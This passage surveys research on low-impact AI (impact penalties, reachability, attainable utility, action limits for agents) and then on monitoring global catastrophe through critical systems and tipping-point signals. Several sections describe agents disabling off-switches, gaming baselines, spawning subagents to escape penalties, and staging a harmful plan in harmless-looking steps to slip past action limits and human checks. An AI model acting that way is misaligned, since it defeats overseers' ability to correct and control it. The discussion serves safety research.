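With many features, this formula can give a tiny R even when an AI has changed the world enormously. Suppose there are 300 yes-or-no features, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, and an AI fixes half of them and leaves the rest to chance. No single set of values would have a probability above 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so R could not exceed that either. Adding up the differences instead of taking the largest would solve this, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the formula might work.

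The choice of features is the more important idea. The designers don't need to know how a catastrophe would come about, because they are betting that no AI can gain great power without disturbing some of a billion varied features. Nobody has to measure the features either, since the AI estimates both probabilities itself. Using the AI's own estimates also keeps accidents out of the penalty. In one of the paper's examples, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which swings a very close election. The AI could not have predicted that, so its estimate of R stays low.

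The designers still have to choose μ. They could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this does not seem especially safe. The designers might lower μ a million times with no effect, and the next step might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe value in between, because if people notice that the AI has done anything, the news could affect research and economic policy, which would itself be a large impact.

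A low-impact AI would also not do some things that people badly want. If an asteroid were heading for the Earth, it would not help to deflect it, because saving the world is a very large change. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs, which each work out one of the two coordinates for aiming a laser. Each has to keep its impact low only on the assumption that the other is switched off. With only one coordinate the laser would miss, so each AI can give its coordinate without breaking its rule, and the two coordinates together let the laser hit the asteroid. The example also shows that actions with low impact on their own can have a large impact together. Armstrong and Levinstein list unwanted cases of this among the known problems with their approach.

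### Preserving options

Later researchers measured what an agent could still do after an action, instead of comparing long lists of features. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, defined the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x. In its simplest form, this is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it cannot. Their impact measure, relative reachability, is

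d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all N possible states y. The result is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

A world that contains only two vases, each either whole or broken, has four possible states. Suppose an agent can break a vase but cannot mend one. While both vases are whole, the agent can reach all four states. If it breaks one, it can reach only two, and the penalty is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. It gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

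Relative reachability doesn't fully solve this problem. With 100 vases, the penalty for breaking the first is still 0.5, because that vase is whole in half of all the states. Breaking the second adds 0.25, and breaking all 100 brings the total to just under 1, only about twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. This would help, but it brings back the value judgements that a general measure of change was meant to avoid.

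Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related method called *attainable utility preservation*. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent maximises its task reward minus λ × penalty ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), where λ has the same role as μ.

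For example, a factory robot might have two auxiliary goals, keeping the floor clean and making widgets. If it does nothing, it could expect rewards of 10 for the floor and 30 for the widgets. A short cut that spills paint would reduce the floor reward to 4, a change of 6, or 0.15 after dividing by the total of 40. Multiplying by λ, which Turner and colleagues set to 0.67 by default, gives a penalty of 0.1. The robot will take the longer way round unless the short cut improves its task reward by more than this penalty. Seizing a second widget machine would raise the widget reward from 30 to 60, for a penalty of about 0.5. The method therefore discourages an agent from gaining power as well as from breaking things.

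Penalising gains also makes the agent easier to switch off. An agent that is off can't achieve any goal, so disabling its off-switch greatly increases what it could achieve. If the penalty counted only losses, the agent would not be penalised for this. In the researchers' tests, agents using relative reachability or a losses-only version of the new method disabled the switch.

The most surprising result was that random auxiliary goals worked. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, but five were enough to prevent the side effects they tested for. Their explanation is that different goals often depend on the same things. For instance, damaged equipment makes it harder to manufacture almost anything. If this holds outside small test worlds, designers could protect goals they had never thought of, which they would need to do when nobody knows what would cause the catastrophe.

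### The choice of baseline

All these measures depend on what the agent compares its effects with. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the problem with a sushi restaurant and a vase on a conveyor belt. The third example below comes from their later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020).

| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
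| Starting state | The world when the agent came on | It takes sushi off the belt so that a diner cannot eat it |
| Inaction from the start | The world if it had never acted | It saves a vase from falling off the belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break |
| Inaction for one step | The world if it had skipped only its latest action | It leaves a door open on its way out, and the wind breaks a vase |

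In the third case, the agent's task is to go to a shop. It receives a penalty for opening the door, because it predicts that the wind will then knock over the vase. But once the door is open, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing more, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and the agent has no reason to close it.

Turner and colleagues used the one-step baseline, while in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues recommended a baseline of inaction from the start. That baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, but the same incentive can make it put a rescued vase back on the belt. The agent avoids returning the vase if the penalty applies only to irreversible losses, because it can always undo the rescue. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, think that some undoing is desirable soon after an action. Reversing a change made long ago could do severe harm, because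 people may have made decisions that depend on it.

The penalty for an action can also be too small when the action's effects are delayed. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary goal gives it one point for every step it stays on, with later points counting slightly less. Disabling the switch at once is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it is the difference between these values, which is only 1. To get the proper penalty of 250, the agent has to predict what would happen if it continued to do nothing. The method passed all five of the researchers' tests when the agent had a perfect model for making such predictions, but failed the off-switch test when it did not.

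Doing nothing can also be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the driver stops steering. An agent that compares its effects with this crash receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would spill it anyway. An inaction baseline has the same weakness whenever the world is already heading for disaster, so an AI that lets an asteroid hit the Earth is scored as having zero impact.

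### Experiments in larger worlds

The early tests used grids with a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a more demanding test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three living neighbours. These rules produce patterns that stay still, oscillate or spread unpredictably.

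A SafeLife agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which do not affect its reward. To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compared the final positions of the green cells with the positions they would have had without the agent. Agents without a penalty for side effects learned their tasks within two million steps but did a lot of damage.

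The researchers also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. It reduced the damage in worlds where nothing changed unless the agent acted, though the agents usually completed less of their task. It worked badly in worlds with "spawners", which create new cells at random. In an area with nothing but spawners, an agent with this penalty would destroy them to stop them from changing the grid. With larger penalties, agents tended to do nothing.

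In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated after the agent had explored at random. The table compares their agent with one trained the same way but without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward |
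|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a still world | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns in a still world | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

The simple penalty caused even fewer side effects in the second and third tasks, but agents earned less reward. Near the spawners, agents with that penalty usually earned nothing. Attainable utility preservation was the better compromise, although agents using it still did a good deal of damage. The researchers tested agents on the same levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase when they used more levels. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

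Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 experiments took another approach. Their agent received a bonus for being able to complete an unknown future task. If the agent needs *n* steps to complete that task from where it is, and would have needed *n*′ steps if it had done nothing, the bonus in a predictable world is proportional to

γ^max(*n*, *n*′)

where γ is slightly less than 1. With γ at 0.9, suppose a future task would have taken two steps but now takes five. The bonus falls from 0.81 to 0.59. If the agent's actions make the task easier, so that it takes only one step, the bonus stays at 0.81. And if inaction would have made the task impossible, the bonus is zero whatever the agent does. It therefore has no reason to save sushi that a diner was going to eat.

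In worlds small enough to calculate the bonus exactly, agents that did so avoided all the side effects. Without the comparison with inaction, the agent interfered with the sushi every time. The exact calculation ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. With an approximation, the agent left about one box stuck per game, compared with all three when there was no bonus. This result was encouraging, but the puzzle was still tiny compared with anything an agent meets outside a simulation.

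Osogami judged in 2025 that impact measures were still limited to relatively simple environments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents. Its method replaces the Q-values with scores from a set of overseers and raises λ after each failure. This is an advance for frequent, repairable harms, but a designer cannot wait for an existential catastrophe before raising λ.

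### Changes that nobody measures

Suppose an AI agent manages a large farm, and its designers penalise changes in river levels, crop yields, air temperature and food prices. The agent pumps water from a deep aquifer, and for twenty years none of those four features changes. Its impact score stays at zero until the wells run dry, by which time the aquifer may take thousands of years to refill.

The same thing can happen with the other measures. Relative reachability gives no penalty if the agent's list of states does not include the aquifer. Attainable utility preservation gives none if the agent does not predict that its auxiliary goals will one day require the water. With a billion features, some would probably change, such as the height of the ground or the amount of electricity the pumps use. But designers can't use every feature. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the AI's own electricity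 use, for instance, because it would reveal directly whether the AI was on.

Unlike a storm, an agent that is penalized for measured changes has an incentive to make unmeasured ones instead. If pumping from the river reduces its reward and pumping from the aquifer does not, it will choose the aquifer. A gap in the list of features therefore does more harm in an agent's reward than in the office's quarterly report.

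Adding more physical detail can also make the measure worse. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI that has slightly disturbed the Earth's motion, which will greatly change the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by how much matter is out of place, killing everyone has a trivial impact compared with letting the orbits change. They conclude that designers have to specify which changes matter to humans. Designers would then need to know less about causes than if they were listing pathways, but they would still need to know what humans value.

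Osogami notes that researchers have done little work on impact measures for agents that see only part of the world. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) models the problem as a partially observable decision process, but the hidden part is the goal that people will eventually want the agent to pursue, not part of its surroundings. Turner and colleagues speculated in 2019 that a few auxiliary goals related to the agent's task would make it cautious in partly observed worlds. For example, an agent trained to handle vases and to clean would later be penalized for making either job easier or harder. The penalty would cover only the things its earlier jobs had taught it about.

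Partial observability also means the designer must choose whether to penalize the change in the average of what the agent could achieve or the average size of the change, a choice that doesn't come up when the agent can see everything. Suppose an action is equally likely to raise or lower what the agent could achieve by 10, depending on a fact it can't observe. The change in the average is zero, but the average size of the change is 10. An agent with the first penalty could gamble with very large effects, as long as the good and bad ones balanced, so a cautious designer would use the second.

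An agent can sometimes avoid a penalty by building another agent. Naiff and Goel explain that penalties on an agent's own power do not automatically apply to a subagent that it creates and does not control, so the subagent can become powerful while the first agent remains as weak as before. Penalties for losing abilities are harder to escape this way, but they allow an agent to disable its off-switch.

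### Osogami's limit on actions

Osogami proposes regulating an agent's actions instead of measuring its effects on the world. Designers decide which actions an agent can take, and the agent can count the actions it takes. Designers would first exclude any action that is dangerous on its own, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining risk comes from combining individually harmless actions, and a longer sequence allows more dangerous combinations.

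He calls a sequence of actions *acceptable* if it involves low existential risk and *strongly acceptable* if it involves very low existential risk, without giving a number for either. In its simplest form, his rule has three steps:

1. Regulators collect evidence that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions is strongly acceptable.
2. They then treat sequences of T actions as acceptable, and agents may take T actions in a row without a human.
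3. If this goes well for long enough, sequences of T actions become strongly acceptable too, and the limit can rise again.

An agent that has not finished after T actions would have to consult a human and continue under careful supervision. Companies would tell the regulator which actions their agent can take, how many it may take in a row, and what evidence they have that shorter sequences are safe. Limits would vary by kind of agent, so one that controls machinery might have a lower limit than one that makes pictures.

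Osogami modeled this reasoning on limits on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. He suggests that experience with smaller models might justify a limit such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations. If every model trained with 10²⁴ operations has behaved well, a model trained with ten times as many is probably not very different. US President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, since repealed, and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 both used 10²⁶.

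Regulators can estimate training compute fairly easily. A common rule of thumb is to multiply a language model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learned from, and then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold. These thresholds leave out computation after training. Osogami considers limiting that too, but finds such a limit hard to define because several people may run the same agent at once, an agent may reuse the stored results of earlier work, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear boundary between training and use. He would keep compute thresholds as one part of regulation and add limits on actions.

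An action limit should hold whatever state the agent starts in. Osogami wants a sequence of actions to be acceptable from every starting state that would normally occur without the agent, so that the regulator never has to find out the actual starting state. He admits that this may look overly conservative, but suggests that the starting state may matter little in practice, because in some mathematical models the probabilities of later states become almost the same wherever the process began. He admits that the real world rarely works like this, and lock-in is a clear exception.

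The assurance a limit offers depends on which starting states count as "normal". Suppose an agent sends 50 messages to army officers about a false radar alarm. In a quiet year, the officers would probably check and do nothing. During a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, the same messages might start a war. If regulators count crises as normal, they have to collect evidence during crises, which are rare. If they exclude crises, the limit offers no assurance when mistakes are most dangerous.

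### A harm that takes exactly 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent needs at least 1,000 actions to cause a catastrophe. It uses the first 999 to raise money, order materials and hire people who don't know what the work is for, and each step looks ordinary. Its last action is to send a message telling those people to begin.

For years, regulators have allowed each agent to take a sequence of up to 999 actions, and no disaster has occurred. They conclude that such sequences are strongly acceptable and raise the limit to 1,000. The next agent to take 1,000 actions causes the catastrophe.

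Osogami's reasoning assumes that no single action taken from a strongly acceptable state causes a catastrophe, and that a strongly acceptable sequence of actions ends in such a state. In this example, the world after 999 actions is one message away from catastrophe, so it is not in a strongly acceptable state. But nothing bad has happened yet, and the regulators can detect the danger only by inspecting the state of the world, which the proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

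Osogami's more exact definition has the same problem. It calls a sequence strongly acceptable if all sufficiently similar sequences are acceptable, and one of his examples treats sequences as similar if their lengths differ by no more than one. A sequence of 999 actions is then strongly acceptable only if every sequence of 1,000 actions is acceptable. Regulators would need to know that 1,000 actions are safe before they could use the rule to permit them. He acknowledges that his assumptions must be supported by empirical studies rather than theory.

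Allowing an agent one more action also greatly increases the number of action sequences available to it. If the agent can choose among ten actions at each step, raising the limit from 999 actions to 1,000 adds 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, nine times as many as all the shorter ones combined. Most of the new sequences are meaningless, but an agent that plans well can search for the few that achieve something new.

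Still, the rule would have prevented this catastrophe, without anyone knowing about the plan in advance, for as long as the limit stayed below 1,000 and humans noticed what was going on when the agent consulted them. The rule is also more reliable if danger grows gradually. An agent that needs 1,000 actions for a catastrophe might do visible but limited damage with 600, which would give regulators a reason to stop raising the limit. The rule is least reliable against plans that stay harmless until the last step, and a capable agent that expected resistance would have good reason to prefer such plans. How many safe runs regulators would need before each increase is a separate statistical question.

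The consultation with a human matters as much as the size of the limit. With a limit of 100, the same plan would need nine approvals. If the human reads a summary that mentions only hiring and purchases, they might give all nine in a few minutes. The limit then determines when a human checks the plan, and its effectiveness depends on how good those checks are.

### Counting actions and agents

Osogami leaves open what should count as one action. He suggests counting steps that have a tangible effect, such as using an online service or contacting a person, and ignoring each word an agent produces while it reasons. This makes sense, but an agent that can write and run programs could put a million operations into one program, and running it could count as a single action.

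He would answer that designers must make every permitted action safe on its own. If the set of possible actions is too open-ended for that, the agent is "not yet fit for deployment". Running any program is clearly an open-ended action, so this condition, taken seriously, would rule out many of today's coding agents before any counting began. Designers could allow only certain kinds of program or count each program's external effects, but both would require close inspection of what the programs do.

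Several agents can also divide a long plan between them. If ten agents take 100 actions each and pass their results to one another, each stays within a limit of 100 actions, but the group takes 1,000. Osogami therefore counts the actions of the whole group. He represents them as an *action graph*, which shows which actions feed into which others, and applies the same reasoning to its size. A graph of N actions is acceptable if all graphs of N − 1 actions are strongly acceptable.

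A central controller could keep this count for the agents it manages. Agents without a controller would have to report their actions to each other. But agents may also cooperate by chance, as when one publishes software and another, owned by a different company, finds and uses it. Neither agent knows about the other, and nobody has a record of their joint graph. Osogami says he has no solution to this. Armstrong and Levinstein had much the same problem with several low-impact AIs. Limiting each agent's impact or actions does not set a limit on what they all do together, which is what matters to an office that watches the whole world.

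An agent could enforce the limit by keeping its own count and shutting down when it reaches the limit, and companies that let their agents continue could face legal penalties. Osogami accepts that these measures would not stop malicious people from evading the rule. It also remains unclear how to make an agent stop reliably.

### How long agents work alone

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and people use them both singly and in large teams. METR also uses human time to measure how long agents can work, based on how long a skilled person would need for the tasks an agent can complete. This measure is useful for comparing models, but it can't be converted directly into Osogami's limit, because an agent may take far less time than a person and use many more or fewer actions.

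Osogami uses sequences of up to 1,000 actions as an example of what regulators might already accept as safe, and he wants to prohibit sequences of "thousands or millions" of optimised actions until there is evidence about them. An agent that uses a tool once every ten seconds would take 1,000 actions in less than three hours, and a hundred such agents working together would take 1,000 in 100 seconds.

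Regulators who adopted the proposal now would therefore have to decide whether to count past long runs as evidence of safety. Counting them might set the first limit so high that it restricted hardly anyone, while excluding them would mean banning many uses that companies already depend on. Past runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from less capable models. A sequence of actions that was harmless when an older agent chose it may be part of a much more effective plan when a newer agent does.

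How fast the limit rises also matters. If regulators started at one action and added another every month, they would take about 83 years to reach 1,000. Osogami says he intends to slow the growth of autonomy, but few governments would accept that pace. Regulators could instead multiply the limit by ten each time, as in his comparison of 10²⁴ with 10²⁵ operations, and get from 1 to 1,000 in three steps. But the last step alone would allow every harm that takes between 101 and 1,000 actions.

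## Warning signs that do not depend on the cause

To notice a danger that nobody has thought of, the imagined government office could start from what people need to stay alive and watch whether they still have it. Limits on AI agents would not help the office notice such a danger, and they would do nothing about asteroids, wars or plagues.

### Critical systems

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024; first published in 2018) describes a catastrophe by the critical systems it damages, the way the damage spreads round the world, and the failures of prevention that allow it. It defines a *critical system* as one whose disturbance beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability "to survive in its current form".

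| Part of the scheme | Groups | Asteroid impact | Virus from a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical systems | Physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole-organism, ecological, sociotechnological | Food supply | Organs of the human body |
| Global spread | Natural processes on a global scale, human networks, replicators | Dust in the atmosphere | A replicator that travellers carry |
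| Failures of prevention | Individual, interpersonal, institutional, beyond institutions | No technology to deflect the asteroid | Careless staff, poor incentives, weak international monitoring |

The critical systems form a hierarchy. Organ failure kills people at once, while food and health systems keep the population at its present size and help it survive shocks. A long water or power outage could also cause social unrest that does more harm than the outage itself.

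How damage spreads matters for monitoring because most failures stay local. Suppose ten farming regions each lose their harvest about once in ten years. If the losses are independent, all ten regions will fail in the same year about once in ten billion years. But a single volcanic eruption could ruin all ten harvests at once by blocking the sunlight they all depend on. The office would learn more from whether regions tend to fail together than from how often each one fails.

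The scheme also shows where one precaution would help against several dangers. For example, a way to produce food without sunlight would help after an asteroid strike, a supervolcanic eruption or a nuclear war, while deflecting asteroids would help with only the first. Avin and colleagues add that helping against several dangers doesn't by itself make such food a priority, since probability, cost and effectiveness matter too.

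Avin and colleagues also hope the scheme will lead researchers to dangers nobody has studied. Its seven groups of systems, three of spread mechanisms and four of failures give 84 combinations, and researchers could ask what might happen in each. Avin and colleagues accept that even an exhaustive search would not rule out surprises.

The scheme gives an office a list of places to look, but no measurements. Later research would still have to determine each system's safe limit.

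### Boring apocalypses

A system can also become fragile long before anything attacks it. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which also dates from 2018, argue that the field has concentrated too much on spectacular events that could kill everyone directly. They use "boring apocalypses" for slower collapses, in which several ordinary problems combine. They borrow a formula from disaster research:

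existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

An earthquake (the hazard) endangers a city only if the city is in an earthquake zone (exposure) and its buildings can collapse (vulnerability).

Liu and colleagues don't give the three terms units. One way to make the formula exact is to read them as the probabilities that a shock happens, that it reaches a critical system, and that the system then fails for good. If a moderate shock has a 50 percent chance of happening this decade, a 40 percent chance of reaching the system, and then a 1 percent chance of causing permanent failure, the risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.2 percent. A spectacular hazard that has a 0.1 percent chance of happening, but would certainly reach and destroy the system, carries half that risk. An office that watched only for that hazard would miss the larger danger. The 1 percent is the hardest of these numbers to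 estimate, because nobody has seen a critical system fail permanently across the whole world.

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise:

- Some come with being human, such as the need for food, water and air.
- Some come from failing to act, such as having no defence against asteroids.
- Some are side effects of what people do, such as growing the same few crops everywhere, which leaves them open to a single disease.
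- Some are deliberate. Nuclear-armed states may keep missiles ready to launch on a warning that could be false, and intelligence services may leave flaws in critical software so that they can use them later.

Vulnerabilities that arise as side effects are probably the most promising for an office to measure. It could count how many varieties of wheat farmers plant, or how many electricity grids use the same control software, without predicting which disease or attack will come. Deliberate vulnerabilities are harder to measure because the people who know about them have reasons to keep them secret.

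The case for boring apocalypses rests largely on civilisations that declined slowly and then fell after a small shock. Those collapses were all local, but Liu and colleagues argue that a similar one could now be global because formerly separate civilisations have merged into one. That is plausible, but the same connections also let one region send food to another, and past collapses can't show which effect is stronger. Vulnerability also doesn't matter for every hazard. Liu and colleagues grant that resilience would not help if a physics experiment somehow made this part of space uninhabitable.

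### Hazards that can escalate

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction approached the question from the other direction. It already had a list of 302 hazards, from flash floods to computer viruses, and wanted to know which could grow into a global or existential catastrophe. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, used 254 responses from experts to choose ten:

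- volcanic gases and aerosols;
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms;
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, and failures of internet-connected devices;
- international armed conflict and the environmental damage it causes.

The researchers ranked hazards by how much the experts agreed, leaving out any hazard with fewer than five answers. All 26 experts who answered about international armed conflict thought it could escalate, while those who answered about flash floods split 38 to 39. This ranking is a poor measure of how dangerous a hazard is. If all five people who answered about an obscure hazard said yes, it would rank above one that 40 out of 41 thought could escalate. Near-Earth objects were among the 302 hazards but not among the final ten, which include algal blooms.

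The original list of 302 hazards did not include climate change or AI as hazards in their own right. The respondents pointed out the gap, and the report discusses both as processes that make other hazards worse. Even a longer list would probably have gaps.

Partly for this reason, Stauffer and colleagues looked for traits that the dangerous hazards share, in the hope that an unknown one would share them too. They found ten:

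1. exponential growth;
2. global reach;
3. rapid cascades from one system to another;
4. irreversible changes to society;
5. the ability to overwhelm emergency services;
6. loss of trust and cooperation;
7. uncertainty;
8. effects that several governments have to manage together;
9. technological origins;
10. a tendency to emerge from new development.

An office could measure some of these warning signs without knowing the cause. It could check whether the number of people affected is doubling at regular intervals, how many countries and systems are in trouble, and whether hospitals or repair crews are falling behind. Uncertainty and an origin in development are less useful as alarms, because nearly every new technology has both and most are harmless.

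The traits also describe hazards that experts already feared, so they may not fit one that nobody has imagined. They don't even fit all ten hazards on the list. A volcanic eruption, for example, has no technological origin and doesn't grow exponentially.

### A short list of features

Taken together, the three works suggest watching a few things that many different dangers would disturb. The table gives one possible list.

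| Feature | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Months of stored food | How long people could eat after harvests fail, for any reason | Food that can't reach those who need it; any danger that leaves food alone |
| Deaths from all causes | A new disease, famine or war, even if nobody has identified it | Infections that kill years later |
| Births | Widespread infertility, which death counts would not show for decades | Its own explanation, since births also fall when people choose smaller families |
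| Share of people with working electricity | Attacks, solar storms, fuel shortages and neglected repairs | A grid that works perfectly until the day it fails |
| Variety of crops, suppliers and software | How much a single fault could destroy at once | Shocks large enough to destroy every variety |

How long food stocks last depends on how much food people can still produce. If the world has *S* months of food in store and production falls to a fraction *f* of what people eat, the stores last *S* ÷ (1 − *f*) months. Four months of food would last ten months if production fell to 60 percent, but only five if it fell to 20 percent. Stauffer and colleagues report that the effects of a very large eruption could last a decade or more. Stored food would therefore give people time to start other kinds of food production, and the office would need to measure how quickly they could do so.

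Death counts include deaths from every cause, but they are a slow warning sign. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so a new disease that killed 100,000 people worldwide would add less than 0.2 percent to the total. Doctors might well notice the unusual cases first. Many countries also take months or years to register deaths, and gaps in the records are likely to be worst in a crisis.

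All five features could look normal while people lost their influence over the future, whether to a human dictator or gradually to AI systems.

Checking whether the lights are on today measures how the electricity grid is performing, but not how much more it could withstand. The office would like to know how close each system is to failing.

### Why systems recover more slowly near a tipping point

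Many systems with a *tipping point*, a threshold beyond which they change abruptly to another state, recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach it. Scientists call this *critical slowing down*. A marble in a bowl behaves similarly. It rolls back to the bottom when nudged, but if the bowl slowly flattens, the marble takes longer to return after each nudge and eventually rolls away. In principle, one can observe this slowing without knowing what is pushing the system toward its tipping point.

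The simplest version follows one quantity, *x*, which measures how far the system is from its normal level:

*x*(next) = φ × *x*(now) + noise

The noise stands for small random shocks. The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a disturbance that remains one step later. It is also the *lag-one correlation*, the correlation between each measurement and the one before it. A disturbance shrinks by half at each step if φ is 0.5, but by only a tenth if φ is 0.9.

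Slower recovery also makes the system fluctuate more, because old shocks are still present when new ones arrive. Let *V* be the variance of *x*, a measure of how widely it fluctuates, and let σ² be the variance of the noise. At each step, the old fluctuations contribute φ²*V* and the new shock contributes σ². If the overall variance is steady, *V* = φ²*V* + σ², and therefore

*V* = σ² ÷ (1 − φ²)

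| Lag-one correlation φ | Variance, as a multiple of σ² | Part of a shock left after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 95% |

When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance almost quadruples, even though the shocks are no bigger. An observer who sees both the correlation and the variance rising has some reason to think the system is losing stability.

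Other changes can produce the same signs. If φ stayed at 0.5 but the variance of the shocks quadrupled, the variance of *x* would rise to 5.33 times the original σ², about the same as when φ reaches 0.9. The correlation would not change, which is why researchers look at both measures. But if the shocks began to last longer, as when brief storms give way to long droughts, the correlation would rise too.

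The method also needs a lot of data. With 50 measurements and a true φ of 0.5, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.12. An office that took one measurement per quarter would need 25 years to compare two sets of 50, and even then it could not reliably tell whether a rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.6 was due to chance. For systems that change within a few years, the office would need daily or weekly data.

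### How well the warnings work

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments. Drake and Griffen (2010, *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*) gave some laboratory populations of water fleas less and less food and kept others in constant conditions. The populations with shrinking food supplies showed signs of slowing down about eight generations before the point at which they could no longer sustain themselves. Carpenter and colleagues (2011, *Early warnings of regime shifts*) gradually added large predatory fish to a lake and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

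Evidence from the past is weaker. Dakos and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, found a rising correlation before eight ancient climate shifts, but studies like this one begin with systems that are known to have tipped. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, showed why that is a problem. They simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point and examined only the few that died out by chance. The usual warning signs appeared in these populations more often than they should have, because a run of bad luck moves a population steadily in one direction, which looks much like slow recovery. Someone who studied only the extinct populations would wrongly conclude that the method had predicted their extinction.

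In a second paper from the same year, *Quantifying limits to detection of early warning for critical transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed transitions. They fitted two models to each set of data, one with constant stability and one with declining stability. They simulated many histories from each and checked how well the warning signs distinguished the two models. The error rates could be severe even under favourable assumptions. A low alarm threshold produced many false alarms, while a high one missed many systems that were losing stability.

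Early warning signals have done little better in later tests on natural systems. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) examined plankton records from lakes around the world. Few of the abrupt changes they found were the critical transitions that the theory describes, and most of the indicators predicted change no better than chance.

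Some transitions give no warning because a large shock pushes the system over the edge while it is still stable, as when someone kicks the marble's bowl. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking*, concluded that this probably explains a series of sudden warmings during the last ice age. Several of the dangers that most worry existential risk researchers are shocks of this kind. Crop yields, for example, don't recover more slowly in the years before an asteroid strike, a laboratory accident or a leader's decision to launch missiles.

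Critical slowing down would be a misleading indicator of lock-in. A regime that is becoming impossible to overthrow recovers faster from each protest or attempted coup, so φ falls and the country fluctuates less. An office that treated slower recovery as the warning sign would conclude that the country was becoming safer. The method can show that the present state is becoming less stable, but someone still has to judge whether that state is worth keeping.

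### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The most prominent application of the method is to the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm surface water north and return cold water south at depth. Its collapse would cool much of northern Europe and shift tropical rainfall. The circulation would be a serious test of the method because few systems are better studied or more important.

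Boers (2021), in *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, found signs in sea temperature and salinity records that the circulation was becoming less stable. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated that it would reach a tipping point around the middle of this century, with a 95 percent range from 2025 to 2095.

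Extrapolation of this kind is very sensitive to small errors. In the standard model of a tipping point, the square of the recovery rate falls linearly to zero as the system approaches the threshold at a steady pace. In an invented example, if the rate was 1 in 1920 and 0.8 in 1970, its square fell from 1 to 0.64 in 50 years and would reach zero around 2059. If the 1970 rate was really 0.9, the square fell only to 0.81 and would reach zero around 2183. A 1970 rate of 0.95 would move the date to about 2433. An error of 0.1 in the rate is well within what one could expect from a few decades of yearly data.

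Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so studies that reach back to the nineteenth century use sea-surface temperature in part of the North Atlantic as a proxy. Ships took far fewer measurements in the early decades, so some changes in the record's statistical properties may reflect better coverage rather than changes in the ocean.

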